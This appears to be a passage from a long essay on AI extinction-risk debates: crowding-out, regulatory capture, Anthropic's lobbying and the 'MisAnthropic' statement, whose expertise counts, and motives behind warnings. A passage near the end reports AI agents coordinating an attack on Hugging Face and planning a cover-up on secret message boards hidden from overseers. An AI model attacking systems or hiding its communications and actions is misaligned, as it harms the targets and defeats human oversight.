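Hoes and Gilardi's title slightly overstates these mixed results, but they did find that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or jobs. The critics' argument, though, is mostly about money, talent and legislators' time, and whatever goes to one danger is unavailable for the other. Survey ratings don't have that limit, since a respondent can give both dangers nine out of ten. An experiment with five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage.

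The evidence that talk of extinction takes legislators' time away from other subjects is thin. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) complain that the Senate devoted one of its nine AI Insight Forums entirely to extinction. That left eight for other subjects. They also regret that Senator Bernie Sanders mentions data centers and labour only in passing before turning to extinction. But their guest Maréchal, a policy researcher, had attended an event Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier, and thought it was mostly "really on point". So Sanders, at least, was still campaigning about work while he worried about extinction.

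Extinction may also be a poor subject for getting public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about existential risk had not mobilised people in a lasting way, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. Ten months later, Coxon's resignation showed that an extinction warning can draw an enormous audience for at least a few weeks.

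Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a narrower complaint, which the experiments don't address. She says Anthropic's safety policy has focused on possible catastrophes since its first version and has neglected harm from current systems. People have already used the company's chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government. A company has limited safety staff, so a policy about future disasters could well draw some of them away from such cases.

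### Two literatures that rarely meet

Researchers who study extinction risk and those who study present harms hardly ever argue in print about whether the first kind of work crowds out the second, though they might be expected to if it did. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, all published by July 2025. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engaged with the other field and one for how far it combined the concerns of both.

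By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, meaning that they did little of either. Among the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much engagement, 59 tried to build common ground, and 32 attacked the other field's whole way of framing the problem. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to make such an attack, but few in either field did (1.48% of ethics papers, or about 26, and 0.34% of safety papers, or about six).

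The term "disengaged" sounds more hostile than it should, since a paper about measuring bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss a machine takeover. The scores are somewhat uncertain. The two researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and reached substantial agreement after the researchers read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores. The study leaves out social media and forums, where much of the argument takes place.

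It also leaves out funding, so it can't show whether one field has grown at the other's expense, but it does show that open hostility is rare in formal research. Researchers in both fields are also suspicious of the industry's evidence. Among the papers that did engage, about three-quarters from each field dealt with how far to trust tests that supposedly show an AI system is safe.

### Laws that suit large firms

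Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. In July 2026 he objected to attempts to label Chinese open models as the product of stolen technology. Anyone can download and adapt these models, and American start-ups build on them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

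In September, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down, Sacks told them to do so without asking the government for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted ordinary product liability to discipline the companies and opposed a system of official approval. This is a good reply to a chief executive who says his own product may be too dangerous to develop quickly.

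Gebru also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, but she fears that there will be no real rules at all, rather than the licensing system Sacks fears, which only giants could afford. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview introduced by Goodman (2026), she says they present their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Both critics could be right about a law that required a licence and then protected licence-holders from lawsuits. Otherwise they are using the same term for opposite plans, though they agree that courts should be able to make AI companies pay for harm.

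Gebru spoke two days after the White House announced its voluntary accord, which fits her description well. But Trump and Zuckerberg, who were both involved in the accord, had played down the danger, so fear of extinction probably doesn't explain it.

Anthropic's record in California doesn't fit Sacks's account very well either. A company that used fear of catastrophe to obtain burdensome rules should have welcomed the state's SB 1047, a bill aimed mainly at AI disasters that cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. But according to Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in July 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. This looks like ordinary lobbying for lighter regulation.

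In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written for congressional offices leaked to the press. Some of the angriest critics were AI safety advocates, who said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said lawmakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that this explanation did not address the draft's central problem.

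The leak supports part of the capture claim, since a company was quietly writing the law that would govern it. But it also shows a weakness in the theory that extinction warnings make capture easier. People who believe a bad law could get everyone killed read draft bills closely, and they objected to this one within days.

### Who gets asked

Bender and Hanna object to relying on the people who build AI, starting with the way politicians cite famous researchers. Hanna complains that when Sanders cites Hinton and Bengio, he learns what people deep in AI research have been thinking about and hears less from those who evaluate actual harms. AI's makers seem the natural people to ask whether a future machine will escape their control, but a nurse or a benefits claimant may know more about who suffers from the systems in use today.

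*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the difference to the meaning of "safety". The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties, so a model could be safe under only one of them. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked if explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner weren't "existential" for the woman they showed. Wang thinks Harris was asking whose safety the summit was about.

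In autumn 2026 governments did consult AI companies first. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September, and six days later Trump had lunch with technology executives. But taking extinction seriously doesn't require consulting these companies first. Most of the steps by which a capable machine could kill everyone involve security, disease, war and government, which AI executives know little about. A government worried about extinction would have invited epidemiologists and generals. Sanders, whom Bender and Hanna criticise for believing the warnings, held his panel on the subject with four academics and no company executives.

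### Replies from the left

Phillips and Futrelle share many of the critics' politics but think the critics are wrong about AI. Phillips grants that the technology industry has hyped one product after another, and that predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Large Hadron Collider, did not come true. But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does eventually come. Phillips argues that plausible suspicions of hype "should not substitute for examining evidence".

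Phillips points out that many of the people calling for precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers with no AI product to sell. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the risk to banks. This is a good answer to the claim that all fear of AI is marketing, but Bailey's warning isn't about extinction. Phillips accepts this, and says that a person needn't find extinction especially plausible to believe that AI could do far more damage than the critics admit.

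Futrelle relies more on the summer's hacking incidents and on the people who quit. In the same week as Coxon, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced they were leaving for METR, an independent evaluator. A person who resigns in protest isn't protecting a career at the company, though he may still own shares in it. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon said both his former employers cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, a criticism few companies would use to promote themselves.

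Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If Sacks meant that Anthropic had arranged it, that is hard to believe, because on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who were demanding a ban on self-improving AI.

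### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the share sale, a group of well-known people accused Anthropic of much of what the critics allege. The Center for AI Safety organised their statement, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public, and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

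Constantin (2026) reports, in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the organisers made three more detailed charges. They said that Anthropic had warned of self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who fear extinction, signed alongside Émile Torres, Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker, who have criticised such fears. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

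In response, Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds and its competitors have to copy it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

The statement counts against the view that all extinction warnings are industry propaganda, because some of the best-known people who warn of extinction tried to embarrass the most prominent company that does the same, just before the largest share sale in history. It also shows that the critics were partly right, since people who fear extinction now agree that at least one company has used that fear to its own advantage.

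The signatories may still disagree about the danger, though. The text only reports what Anthropic warns of, so someone who considers the warning nonsense can sign the text to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Some signatories also have interests of their own, including a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

### If the motive were proved

Suppose leaked emails proved that an AI company's chief executive talked about extinction only to impress investors. If he would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, it was never evidence either way. A listener who had put the danger at 10% before hearing him should therefore go back to 10%, but the emails would be no reason to go lower. If a scientist with nothing to gain is twice as likely to give the same warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, her warning should still raise the listener's estimate from 10% to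 18%.

The motive behind a claim matters most when others can't check the argument or repeat the experiment and have to take the claim on trust, as with a company's account of systems it hasn't released. Gebru and Sacks are right to be suspicious of executives, but their suspicion has little bearing on researchers who work outside AI companies and give reasons anyone can examine.

The philosopher Huw Price makes a similar point against a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine worked to the advantage of technology firms. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies that people who warn of disasters often face attacks on their motives, and that good safety procedures disregard such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*.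 Engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died.

Price's title refers to his main principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the danger from AI needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it. An obvious objection is that the principle would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities come from the people whose expertise is in dispute, so this answer assumes that they deserve some trust. His principle is a good reason to pay for research into the danger, but it doesn't show that a worried speaker knows more than a calm one. (Price co-founded the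 existential risk centre at Cambridge, so *Nature* could have questioned his motives too.)

### What the critics claim to know

The critics also claim to understand limits of language models that the public doesn't. Bender and several co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a program that pieces words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. In May 2026, when Bender and Hanna played a clip of the AI professor David Krueger warning about autonomous agents, Bender replied that these were just "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software so they could take "random actions" in the world.

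Within a few months, that description looked less accurate. According to Futrelle, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face in July, and planned it and an attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had built for themselves. The agents may have understood nothing, but their actions weren't random. In September, OpenAI's agents also solved one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics. Either these systems do more than piece together familiar patterns, or doing so can achieve much more than the parrot comparison implies.

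Bender is an expert on language, and her claim that the models don't grasp meaning may still be right, because it is partly a claim about what meaning is. But she was wrong to infer from it what the models would be able to do. Hinton made a comparable mistake about radiologists. A lack of understanding isn't very reassuring in any case. Viruses and bacteria don't understand anything, yet plenty of them "can take us out", as Bender remarks in the same episode.

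The critics also exaggerate how many scientists agree with them. Maréchal refers to an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the fear of extinction is "cuckoo", and neither Bender nor Hanna objects. AI Impacts' surveys suggest otherwise. Even with a generous allowance for who chose to answer, a substantial minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously. Bender also jokes that Sanders's panellists arguably weren't AI scientists, which is unfair to Krueger at least. She and Hanna object when politicians listen to leading AI researchers, so they can't consistently dismiss other speakers for not being AI researchers.

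Some of what the critics say has held up better. *The AI Con* describes the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as thin or even "nonexistent". The summer's break-ins are some evidence that people may lose control of AI agents, so "nonexistent" is too strong, but the evidence that such a loss of control would kill everyone is still thin. Gebru's description of current systems as "faulty, unreliable" is also still accurate, since an AI that solves a famous mathematical problem can botch an ordinary task. But faulty software that can break into other people's computers is dangerous too, so her description is no reason to worry less.
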